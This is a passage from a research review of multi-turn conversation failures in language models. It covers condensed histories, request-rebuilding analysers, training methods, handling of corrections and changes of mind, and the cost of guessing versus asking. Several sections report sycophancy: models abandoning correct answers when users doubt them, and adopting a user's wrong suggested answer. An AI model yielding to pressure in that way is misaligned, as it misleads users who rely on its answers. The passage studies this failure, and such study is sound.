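Ordinary summaries did not help on the database problems. When a model condensed the history faithfully, without looking for errors, the score fell from 56% with the full history to 53% with one model call per turn and 48% with two. A faithful summary also preserves the mistakes. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with condensed histories, which narrowed the performance gap between one message and several across 13 models. The AC3 researchers rebuilt that method with a different model doing the condensing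 and found little effect. However, this was a weak test of a method meant for longer chats, because most of the 107 conversations were too short to trigger it and it altered only 6.

### The old answers mislead a reviewer too

The analyser's first step is to work out the request without the assistant's messages. When the AC3 researchers included them in this step, most of the benefit disappeared.

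| | Mathematics | Python | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analyser | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Analyser works out the request from user messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Analyser also sees the assistant's messages | 40% | 11% | 8% |

On mathematics and Python tasks, using an analyser that had read the old answers gave worse results than using no analyser. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said did not close the gap. Drops of 40 points are hard to attribute to chance, though the exact figures are uncertain because they come from single runs on small sets of difficult problems.

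The same risk arises when a user asks an assistant to check its own work or to list the requirements from a muddled chat before starting a new one. A model that sees only the user's messages would produce a safer list.

Even with clean instructions, AC3 is not good at telling useful old text from harmful old text. In one test, the researchers inserted a false statement into each of 126 conversations, and Reset removed it in 123. In another, they reran the last turn of 30 conversations with and without each of 111 passages that the assistants had written themselves. Removing a passage made almost no difference on average, and a minority of passages caused the harm. Reset kept only 5 of the 66 passages on which the researchers could check it, and none of the useful ones. AC3 therefore seems to work by starting again from a good statement of the request rather than by picking out the mistakes.

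### Does the fault lie in reading the user's intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that models can solve these tasks but fail to work out what the user wants. Users leave things out in different ways, and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would mean. On this view, an early guess is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness, and neither larger models nor better training alone can fix the problem, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

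They express the argument as a formula. If C is the conversation so far, I is a possible intent and R is a reply, then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum runs over all possible intents. The first factor is how likely the model is to give that reply if it knows the intent, and the second is how likely it is to infer that intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues hold that the first factor stays about the same when a request arrives in pieces, so the loss must come from the second.

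The formula depends on a disputed assumption. The full version of the first factor is P(R | I, C), since the model conditions on the conversation when it writes the reply. Liu and colleagues drop the C, which assumes that once the model has inferred what the user wants, its earlier answers have no further effect. But a model could correctly infer that Jay needs 60 snowballs and still copy a faulty step from its earlier working.

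The claim about missing information doesn't fit the sharded tasks either. It is true in the early turns, when nobody could know about the melting, but by the last turn the user has supplied every detail. Models do well when they get the same details in one list, so here the model is failing to use information it has. The claim fits truly ambiguous requests better. If an employee types only "Chart last quarter's sales", a larger model can't tell from those words which quarter the company uses.

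Liu and colleagues cite a performance loss of about 60% across models of all sizes as evidence that scaling doesn't help. They appear to have confused the share lost with the share kept, since the losses in the sharding experiment were 34–50%. The larger models in that experiment did lose about as much as the smaller ones. But all 15 models came out within little more than a year, so their similar losses can't establish a limit on later models. In Li and colleagues' test, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and GPT-4o lost 19.

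Liu and colleagues also built a remedy called a mediator, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites the user's messages as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows a few rules that another model drew up by comparing failed conversations with successful single messages. The scores below are averages over the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Model | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator | Full instruction |
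|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5% | 72.6% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 60.8% | 81.9% | 94.7% |

These large gains don't favour one account over the other, because the mediator also deletes the old answers by sending the assistant a fresh request without them. One of the mediator's rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. Separating the two explanations would have required comparing the mediator with plain deletion. The experiment also doesn't show that the mediator learns the habits of individual users, because the same simulated user took part in every conversation.

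The mediator reads the old answers and still writes a good request, which seems to conflict with the AC3 finding. The two teams used different models and instructions, and AC3's test used problems chosen for their difficulty, so either could explain the difference.

The two accounts are compatible. An assistant can misread a request because the user left something out, and then stick to the misreading because it is in the transcript. A clarifying question could prevent the misreading, and removing it from the transcript helps keep the assistant from sticking to it.

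### Losses that begin with a search

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, so a request given in pieces can fail at the search, before the model writes anything. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* describes a September 2026 experiment that separates the search stage from the writing stage. The researchers took 750 questions that each needed facts from several passages and cut them into shards. They ran ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations, with seven search methods and also without search. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

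In the table, the loss from rewording is the drop from FULL to CONCAT, and the loss from spreading is the further drop to SHARDED. A negative number is a gain.

| Search method | Lost by rewording | Lost by spreading over turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (matches meaning) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG (picks out names first) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
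| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

With keyword search, rewording caused the whole loss, and the extra turns helped because the system searched again after each one. With HippoRAG, which uses a language model to pick out the names in a question before searching, the extra turns caused most of the loss. So an assistant that relies on keyword search would gain little from deleting its old answers if the search had already missed the right documents.

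Even when the system found every relevant passage both for the full question and over the course of the conversation, it still scored 11.6 points lower in the conversation. The researchers conclude that models fail to combine evidence from different turns. Another possible reason is that on each turn the assistant received the conversation so far and the passages from the latest search, but not the passages from earlier searches. If it found a fact in the second turn and needed it in the fourth, its only record of that fact may have been what it wrote in the second. Deleting the old answers would then remove the evidence too, as it did in the telephone support tasks.

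### Training models to recover

*MAIGO* aims to train a model to ignore its own earlier mistakes, so that nobody has to edit the transcript. The method uses two copies of the same model. One takes part in a sharded conversation as normal and receives its own earlier replies as input. The other receives the user's messages without those replies and, for the last turn, the full instruction as well. Training pushes the first copy's choice of words towards the second's, so the model learns to reply as if its old answers weren't there. The method needs no answer key and doesn't change how people use the model afterwards.

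Over the four right-or-wrong tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average sharded score rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while the best of the three other training methods reached 57.6%. Its score on full instructions barely changed, from 79.3% to 78.6%. Function calls improved most, from 17.8% to 46.8%, and were also the task where deletion had helped most. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 50.7% to 66.1%. These figures come from versions trained separately for each task, but one version of Qwen trained on all four did about as well and scored 68.3%.

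The researchers also removed parts of the training to see which mattered. Without the part that covers the middle turns, Qwen scored 61.6% and kept about two-thirds of the gain. Teaching the model to give a good last answer despite a bad history seems to have helped more than teaching it to write better replies along the way.

The training in *Found in Conversation* also pairs two copies of a model. It raised sharded scores to 92–100% of the original scores on a single message containing all the shards. After *MAIGO*'s training, Qwen's sharded score was 84% of its score on the full instruction. The two figures use different baselines and models, so they don't show which method is better. But both count against the claim that better training can't close the gap, since neither method made the model larger or gave it information about a particular user's habits.

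All the models in these training experiments are small, with at most about eight billion parameters in *MAIGO*'s case. The researchers tested them on the same kinds of task they were trained on, and the simulated users mostly added details. A model that has learned to disregard its old answers when a new detail arrives may or may not do the same when the user corrects it with "No, I meant the fiscal quarter."

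## How models handle corrections and changes of mind

A user who objects to an assistant's answer may be mistaken, or may not say exactly what is wrong. For example, an employee who types "Are you sure?" under a correct chart may just be nervous. If the chart is wrong and the employee types "That's not right", the assistant still doesn't know whether the problem is the months, the regions or the currency.

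### Three ways to challenge an answer

Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models 2,511 solvable and 2,600 unsolvable mathematics problems, then challenged every answer with three separate follow-ups: "Are you sure?", "Are you sure that 12 is correct?" (where 12 is the model's own answer), and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was a plausible size but not the right answer to any of the solvable problems.

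The table covers the solvable problems, and the ranges are across the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely changed their answers, whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also dropped more than a third of its right answers. Since 95% of its first answers were right, this lowered its overall accuracy. On average, each challenge led it to drop about 900 right answers and correct about 80 wrong ones.

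The same habit helped on the unsolvable problems, such as one in which Faye lays out 16 rows with −6 crayons in each. DeepSeek at first handled only 18% of these correctly and usually invented a number for the rest, but after a challenge it handled 54% correctly. A challenge that contains no information can therefore help when most first answers are wrong, but do harm when most are right.

Mistral was the most sensitive to wording. It kept 92% of its right answers when the challenge repeated the answer, but only 64% after a bare "Are you sure?" After "Shouldn't it be 36?", it replaced 79% of its wrong answers with new wrong ones.

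The paper's title calls Claude a "second-guesser", which fits its behaviour on the unsolvable problems. After the user suggested 36 as the answer, Claude gave that answer in 1,127 cases, or 43%. On solvable problems, it kept nearly all its right answers. Perhaps a model is easier to lead when it has no answer of its own.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Claude got only about 50 solvable problems wrong, so its range of 11.8–23.5% corresponds to about 6 to 12 problems. An appendix table lists DeepSeek's final accuracy on solvable problems as 37%, but the rates above imply about 62%.

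### Refusing a correction and dropping a right answer

A model can refuse a valid correction, or it can abandon a correct answer because the user doubts it. A test that counts only one of these errors will reward the other. For example, if a test challenges only correct answers, a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score.

Lachenmaier and colleagues measured how often models dropped right answers, but not how often they refused valid corrections, because no follow-up in their study contained one. "Are you sure?" leaves the model to find the mistake alone, and the suggested answer, 36, was always wrong for the solvable problems. GPT-4o's low correction rate on those problems shows that it was poor at finding its own mistakes when prompted, but it might have accepted the right number if someone had supplied it.

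Other experiments give models useful feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a second model that could see the right answers explained the tested model's mistakes to it. The tested models improved, but most of their remaining errors came from failing to apply the feedback rather than from faults in it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares attempts to improve a faulty response with and without a user's comments on it. On realistic examples, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the comments and 89% with them. A small model went from 26% to 53%.

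Vague doubt is less useful, at least for facts. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, uninformative challenges made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. When a user proposed another answer, nearly all the persuasive effect came from that answer rather than from the expression of doubt. A model can find a mistake in a sum by reworking it, but it can't work out the name of a snake's voice actor, which would explain why DeepSeek's record in mathematics looks inconsistent with these findings. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that an uninformative challenge can help models correct themselves if they are allowed to reason before they answer.

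Stubbornness and sycophancy (giving in to the user) don't have to trade off. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores them separately, using multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were sycophantic but not stubborn, while the full GPT-5 scored low on both, with one exception for stubbornness.

Newer models still differ in how well they resist pressure. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presents a correct solution to an engineering problem and insists it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution in 98.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 76.0%. All three confirmed correct solutions more often than they solved the problems themselves, so resisting pressure is partly a separate skill from solving the problems.

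### Correcting a misunderstood instruction

In all these tests, the user disputes an answer. In a third-position repair, such as "No, I meant the fiscal quarter", the user instead corrects a misreading of the request. *Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) tested models on these repairs with 795 short dialogues about moving blocks on a virtual table. The ten blocks looked alike, so even a careful description could fit several. An online worker told a simulated robot which block to move, the robot pointed to one, and the worker corrected the robot if it was wrong.

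The researchers then gave the dialogues to models and to people who had not taken part, and asked them to pick the block.

| | From the instruction alone | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, trained on the task | 16% | 60% |
| Idefics2 8B, trained on the task | 21% | 43% |

Picking at random would give 10%. The models gained far more from the corrections than people did, partly because people had less room to improve. These corrections were also unusually informative because they gave directions from the block the robot was pointing to. The listener could learn from "the one to the right" both that the choice was wrong and where to look.

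The training method also affected accuracy. In ordinary training on a transcript, a model learns to predict every word, including the robot's wrong choice. When Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues trained the models only on the final answer, accuracy after a correction rose from 44% to 54% for LLaVA and from 26% to 47% for Idefics2. The models are old and the task depends heavily on vision, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current assistant would handle a correction in text.

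### Why "that's wrong" is weak evidence

Unlike a plain rejection, a correction such as "the one to the right" or "I meant the fiscal quarter" identifies the misreading. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) give the example of a user who is booking a flight and says "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant misreads this and keeps only flights that leave before six, so every flight it then offers is wrong. When the user turns one down, the assistant learns that this flight is wrong, but not whether it misjudged the time, the price or the number of stops.

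Their method, LOCI, estimates which inference is to blame. It considers each thing the user might want and checks which of the assistant's inferences would rule it out. If inference i allows option x, then ℓᵢ(x) = 1, and if it rules x out, ℓᵢ(x) = 0. The corruption score of inference i is

cᵢ = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

where b(x) is the probability that the user wants x, and the sum runs over all the options. The score is the total probability of the options that the inference rules out.

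To get b(x), LOCI weights each option by multiplying its starting probability by a factor for each inference. The factor is high (say, 0.9) if the option fits the inference and low (say, 0.1) if it doesn't. LOCI then drops the rejected option and scales the remaining weights to add up to one.

Suppose the assistant infers that the user wants a direct flight, under $300, before 6 p.m. It offers the only flight that fits all three criteria, and the user rejects it. Four flights are left, each equally likely to be the one the user wants.

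| Flight | Inferences it conflicts with | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m., direct, $250 | before 6 p.m. | 0.081 | 32% |
| 8 p.m., direct, $280 | before 6 p.m. | 0.081 | 32% |
| 3 p.m., one stop, $200 | direct | 0.081 | 32% |
| 9 p.m., one stop, $240 | before 6 p.m., direct | 0.009 | 4% |

The departure time scores 68%, since it rules out the 7, 8 and 9 p.m. flights. The direct flight scores 36% and the price scores zero. The scores can add up to more than 100% because the assistant may have made several mistakes.

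LOCI then compares the highest-scoring inference with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, LOCI keeps all the inferences and continues. If the score is between the two, it asks the user to verify the inference, for example with "Do you need to leave before 6 p.m.?" If the score is above the upper threshold, it removes the inference without asking. This saves the user a question when the inference is wrong, but if it was right, the assistant may have to ask about it again.

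Morosini and colleagues tested LOCI on a version of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B tried to identify an animal, food, object or place. After the model's first wrong guess, they counted each further question, check or wrong guess as one interaction. LOCI needed 8.1 interactions on average, compared with 20.2 for checking the most recent inference first and 41.8 for starting again. In each of the four categories, LOCI needed 46–79% fewer interactions than the best alternative.

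The saving was smaller in more realistic booking conversations, about hotels and similar services, into which the researchers had inserted errors. LOCI needed 2.63 interactions, 17% fewer than the 3.17 needed when starting again. Starting again was the best alternative to LOCI there, probably because the user could restate a price or an area in one turn. Laban and colleagues' advice to open a new chat therefore makes most sense when the details are easy to restate.

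Llama was poor at finding its own misreadings. Recovery took longer when it ranked its inferences by how likely they were to be wrong. Using LOCI's ranking instead reduced the number of interactions by 41%. This fits the finding from the work on rebuilding requests that a reviewer does worse after reading the assistant's old answers.

LOCI needs a list of everything the user might want, which is practical for flights but not for essays. It also assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout. If a user sees the afternoon flights and decides they would rather leave in the evening, they will reject the next offer. LOCI would then look for a misreading that hadn't happened.

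### Proposing a change and then rejecting it

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* introduces a test called Intent-Eval for this kind of case. It has 414 tasks in mathematics, code, database queries and function calls, all adapted from Laban and colleagues' sharded tasks. In one of them, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the total price. Each task has four versions:

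- **Original.** The user gives the details one at a time. The answer is $300.
- **Neutral.** After mentioning the 4 bags, the user asks two harmless questions, such as how the number of bags enters the calculation. The answer is still $300.
- **Rejected.** The user suggests 2 bags instead, then says "Ignore that revision." The answer is still $300.
- **Accepted.** The user suggests 2 bags, then says "Let it change as proposed." The answer is now $150.

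The remaining details follow, and only the final answer counts. The researchers also put the tasks into single messages. The scores are averages over eight models.

| | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Neutral | not tested | 51.0% |
| Rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |
| Accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |

Models scored 90.9% when a single message stated the changed task without mentioning the old version, so the changed tasks were barely harder than the originals.

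Giving the details over several turns causes by far the largest loss, 36 points. Rejecting a proposal lowers the score by another 8 points and accepting one by 5.5, but most of this may have little to do with changing one's mind, since two harmless questions lower it by 4.4. Compared with this neutral version, rejecting a proposal lowers the score by 3.6 points and accepting one by only 1.1.

The single-message results are better evidence that abandoned content confuses models, because extra turns can't explain the drop in scores. A rejected proposal lowered scores by 7.5 points and an accepted one by 5.7. The larger drop after a rejection seems odd, since the user ends up where they started. Rejection may do more harm because the rejected value is the last one the user mentioned. The decision message never repeats a value, so a model that uses the latest number will be right after an acceptance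 and wrong after a rejection. A real user might restate the value, as in "No, keep it at 4 bags."

Some models did well on code across the four conversations, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring 85–93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 86–95%. But every proposed change in the code tasks only renamed a function, so these scores don't measure how well models cope when a user rethinks what a program should do. Other models had strange results on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 88% on both the original and accepted versions, but 58% after the two harmless questions. This large drop may come from how it presented its final answer rather than from trouble with programming, though the results don't settle this.

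### Does the abandoned version cause the errors?

Intent-Eval took tasks that a model got right in the original conversation but wrong after a change, and searched the wrong answers for content that no longer applied. Across ten models, 446 of the 748 new errors (60%) after a rejected proposal contained that proposal. After an accepted change, 201 of 649 new errors (31%) contained the old requirement.

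In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 a task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the model must work out how much more Jairus earns if each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus, then said the change didn't work for them. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite error in another problem, where it kept using 20% after the user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of Greta's pay.

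In these examples, the abandoned value clearly caused the error, but the percentages are harder to interpret. The search covered the whole final response, including explanations and code comments, so it would count an answer that mentioned the rejected price only to say it no longer applied. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) treats this as a separate fault, in which a model makes the requested change but still describes the version it replaced. The researchers also don't report how often correct answers mentioned abandoned content, which would be a useful comparison. After accepted changes, more than two-thirds of the new errors contained no trace of the old requirement, and some of those must be ordinary variation between runs.

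A further experiment gives better evidence that rejected content does harm, because accuracy fell further as the user proposed and rejected more changes to the same requirement. After four rejected changes, the most tested, accuracy averaged over four models was 20.8 points lower than in the original conversation, compared with 8.1 points lower when the same number of extra turns went to neutral questions. The first proposal lowered accuracy the most. When the user followed a decision with neutral questions, accuracy fell by about another 3 points instead of recovering.

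### Small revisions and new tasks

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found that revisions alone did much less harm. They worked backwards from existing test questions, making the original question the last turn and inventing what the user might have wanted before. If the original asks for a restaurant in Brooklyn, the user might first ask for one in New York and then type "How about Brooklyn?" Because the conversation always ends at the original question, the test's answer key still works.

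The comparison covered three kinds of turn, in which the user added a detail, revised one, or switched to a related task that kept some of the same details, such as booking the restaurant after finding it. GPT-5.5's scores were as follows, with each kind of turn happening twice.

| | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
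| Details added | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revising details lowered scores by at most 4 points, and the gain on software repair amounts to two tasks out of 50. Switching tasks lowered scores much more in mathematics and database queries. In web research, adding details late did the most harm, perhaps because the model had already put its effort into searching for the wrong thing.

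GPT-5.1 scored zero on software repair once the user switched tasks, and Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero when all three kinds of turn occurred. These scores overstate the failure because Tack and colleagues limited models to 100 tool calls per turn, and GPT-5.1, for one, used them up reading files instead of changing them. DeepSeek V3.2's score did not drop, but the researchers had raised its limit to 200.

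The difference from Intent-Eval probably comes from when the revision happens. In Intent-Eval, the user changes a detail while others are still missing, so the model may already have built an answer on invented numbers. In Tack and colleagues' revision-only conversations, the user seems to have given every detail at the start, and only the values changed. The task also matters. *TRIAD* (2026) reports that when people search a collection over several turns, most of the performance loss comes from sessions where they revise a condition. Reading only the latest message did worse than reading the full history in all 22 comparisons.

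Frequent changes can do much more damage. Zhang and colleagues built conversations in which the user repeatedly replaced some requirements and withdrew others. Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, fully solved 58–64% of 125 tasks when they got the final version directly, but only 18–26% after the most changeable conversations. Length alone doesn't explain the drop. In a control conversation with the same number of turns, the user gave the final task at the start and then kept confirming that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a single message and 0.47 for the matching conversations with changes. However, the control also removed gradual disclosure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changes of mind.

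### Knowing the current request is not enough

If models failed because they misidentified what the user wanted, restating the request should fix the problem. Tack and colleagues had GPT-5.1 state the user's current request after each turn of the mathematics conversations. It was right 98% of the time after one revised detail and 96% after two, but 89% after one switch of task and 82% after two. It therefore misidentified the request mainly when the task itself changed.

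They also gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the current request on every turn of the database conversations. Its score after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.78 when it got the final task in one message, but averaged 0.37 in multi-turn conversation. They built a tracker, StateForge, that lists the user's current requirements. When the user replaces one, the tracker deletes it along with any conclusions the assistant drew from it. This list raised the model's average score to 0.47, and a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55. With both lists, the old conversation was still in the transcript, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. StateForge also did not clearly beat simpler recaps that used the same number of model calls.

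Training can also help. The Intent-Eval researchers trained four small models with paired copies, much as in *MAIGO*. Here the copy that set the example saw only the task as it stood after the user's decision. That task called for 4 bags if the user had rejected the change and 2 if the user had accepted it.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.1% | 59.4% | 13.3 |
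| Neutral | 42.7% | 55.6% | 12.8 |
| Accepted | 41.0% | 50.9% | 10.0 |
| Rejected | 31.5% | 38.6% | 7.1 |

Average accuracy rose by 10.8 points, but the gain was smallest where the user had rejected a change. The gap between the original and rejected versions grew from 15 points to 21. The training seems to have made the models better at conversations in general, but not much better at ignoring a proposal the user had rejected. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, accuracy after a rejected proposal fell from 38% to 23%.

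## When a wrong guess costs less than a question

A wrong guess may be less trouble for the user than a question, provided the user notices the mistake and the assistant fixes it when told. The experiments on corrections give reason to doubt that the assistant always will. But an assistant that never guessed would be tiresome too, because the user would have to answer a question every time, even when a guess would have been right.

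### Adding up the cost of a guess

Suppose again that an employee types "Chart last quarter's sales." The assistant can ask "Calendar or fiscal?" or it can guess and chart January to March. Either way, the employee has to wait for the right chart and read it, so the comparison can leave that time out. The rest of the comparison depends on seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | chance that the guess is right |
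| q | cost of a question |
| r | cost of a correction |
| d | chance that the user notices a wrong guess |
| s | chance that the assistant recovers after a correction |
| F | further cost if it doesn't recover |
| H | harm from a wrong guess that the user doesn't notice |

A right guess adds no cost. If the guess is wrong and the employee notices, they spend r on the correction, and with probability 1 − s the assistant gets it wrong again, which costs a further F. If the employee doesn't notice, the harm is H. The average loss from a wrong guess is therefore

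L = d[r + (1 − s)F] + (1 − d)H

Suppose for now that a question always settles the matter. The assistant should then guess when

(1 − p)L < q

which is the same as saying that p must be above 1 − q/L, the break-even point.

The figures below are illustrative and given in seconds of the employee's time. The guess has a 70% chance of being right. A question takes 20 seconds to read and answer, and a correction takes 40, because the employee has to find the fault, type the correction and wait. If the assistant fails to recover, the employee gives up and spends five minutes making the chart by hand (F = 300). If nobody notices the wrong chart, someone later spends an hour redoing a forecast (H = 3,600).

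| | Average loss from a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User notices every error, every correction works | 40 | 12 | 20 | guess | 0.5 |
| User notices every error, 60% of corrections work | 160 | 48 | 20 | ask | 0.875 |
| User notices 90% of errors, every correction works | 396 | 119 | 20 | ask | about 0.95 |

When every correction works, guessing is better than asking. A correction takes twice as long as a question, but the employee has to make one only three times in ten.

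When 40% of corrections fail, those failures account for most of the loss. With the other numbers unchanged, guessing would be better than asking only if more than 91% of corrections worked. GPT-4o did much worse than that in the block-moving dialogues, though the task was visual and hard for an older model.

When the employee misses one wrong chart in ten, only 3% of requests end in an unnoticed error, but those errors account for 108 of the 119 seconds. The employee would have to notice more than 99% of wrong charts for guessing to be the better choice. If a program acts on the guess before anyone sees it, as with an order dispatched overnight, d is zero and every wrong guess causes the full harm H. If H is still an hour, the guess would need a 99.4% chance of being right to be better than asking.

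### When the question fails too

Asking a question doesn't always lead to the right chart. Su and Healey's small models often gave a wrong answer even after asking. Suppose the assistant still fails after 10% of questions, and each failure adds F = 300 seconds. Asking then takes an average of 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 50 seconds. Where 60% of corrections work, guessing takes 48 seconds, so it is again slightly better. If questions never failed, asking would be 28 seconds faster than guessing.

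Failures that would have happened anyway should not be counted as a drawback of asking. An assistant that misreads the sales table will draw a wrong chart even when it has the right quarter, and Su and Healey's models often failed on clear turns too.

The user's reply can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies assistants that must tell a real change in a user's preferences from a tampered memory. In its formal model, an error has a penalty of 1, a question has a fixed penalty, and the answer is wrong with some probability below one half. If the assistant simply follows the answer, asking is better only when its chance of error without asking exceeds the sum of the question's penalty and that probability. This is a mathematical result, not evidence about how accurate people's replies are.

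Asking a question may also make the user less watchful. In *Is That Clear?*, participants accepted 52% of faulty responses unchanged after answering clarifying questions, compared with 39% without questions. After questions, they accepted 60% of faulty responses when the error was in a part of the decision the questions had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. An employee who has just typed "fiscal" may therefore be less likely to check which months the response used.

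This affects the case with the hour of harm. Suppose every correction works, but the assistant still draws the wrong chart after 10% of questions. If the employee notices 90% of those charts, the average loss from asking is about 60 seconds. If they notice only 80%, it is about 95 seconds. That is still less than the 119 seconds lost by guessing, but the advantage of asking has shrunk by more than half.

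The lower vigilance also saves time. Participants spent an average of 53 seconds reading a correct response when they had answered questions first, and 76 seconds when they had not. That 23-second saving would by itself offset a 20-second question. Unfortunately, participants who had answered questions spent no longer on faulty responses than on correct ones.

### How long do corrections take?

Few experiments measure this trade-off in minutes. *Dango* (2025) does, in a user study of an assistant that writes data-cleaning scripts. When the assistant asked no questions, 49% of participants got a wrong script at the first attempt and took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds to fix it. When it asked multiple-choice clarifying questions, 34% got a wrong script and took an average of 2 minutes 25 seconds.

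Averaged over all participants, including those who had nothing to fix, fixing took 79 seconds without questions and 49 seconds with them. So the questions saved time overall if people could answer them in less than about 30 seconds. In a more basic version, also without questions, 57% of participants got a wrong script and took just over 4 minutes to fix it, which averages to 140 seconds across all participants. Moving from this version to the one with easily editable steps therefore saved about twice as much fixing time as adding the questions did.

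These corrections took far longer than the 40 seconds in the chart example. A script has many parts that could be wrong, and the user has to work out which one is. For tasks like this, the break-even p is higher, unless the questions take longer to answer too.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of choosing between a guess and a question by expected value is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read the user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user whether they wanted one, or do nothing.

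Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The expected value of acting is then

p × (value if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if they don't)

where p is the probability that the user wants the service. The same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing. The values below are invented to show how it works.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
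| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, doing nothing is best when p is below 40%, asking is best from 40% to 75%, and acting is best above 75%. Asking is best in the middle range because it avoids very bad outcomes, though it never produces the best one. If asking annoyed people enough, it would never be the best choice, and the program would need only one threshold, between acting and doing nothing.

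The thresholds depend on the circumstances. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted calendar window is worse at those times. It is lower on a large screen, where the window covers less, and when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the program fails to help. LookOut let users assign their own values to these outcomes or enter the two thresholds directly.

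A person who types a request to a chat assistant has already said they want something, so doing nothing is seldom an option. The remaining threshold is between asking and acting, which is the break-even p of the chart example. Horvitz assigns a single value to everything that follows an unwanted action, while the formula for the chart separates noticing, correcting and recovering, which a developer can try to improve separately.

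Researchers still use the same rule. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which traces the rule to work by Paek and Horvitz in 2000, assigns each question a fixed cost and counts its benefit only through the answer it leads to. *CATWAY* (2026) applies the rule to robots, which should ask only if the reply would reduce the expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of asking. Like single-turn ambiguity tests, however, its cost table assigns no cost to a question about an ambiguous instruction, which favours asking.

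### Doubt about the meaning is not enough

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) limits the number of questions instead of penalizing each one. In its test, a system may ask about a fixed share of its inputs, such as 10%, and must choose the ones where a reply will improve its answer most.

A model can be unsure because the user's meaning is unclear or because it doesn't know the answer, and asking the user helps only with the first. To measure only uncertainty about the user's meaning, one method has the model write a clarifying question, generate ten replies a user might give, and group the replies that mean the same thing. For the question of how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations. The more evenly the replies are spread across these groups, the stronger the case for asking.

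The method worked moderately well on models that are now long out of date. When GPT-3 could ask about 10%, 20% or 30% of the questions in AmbigQA, it gained 17%, 29% and 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them. Choosing at random would have gained 10%, 20% and 30%. On translation with a 30% limit, the method gained 24%, which is worse than chance.

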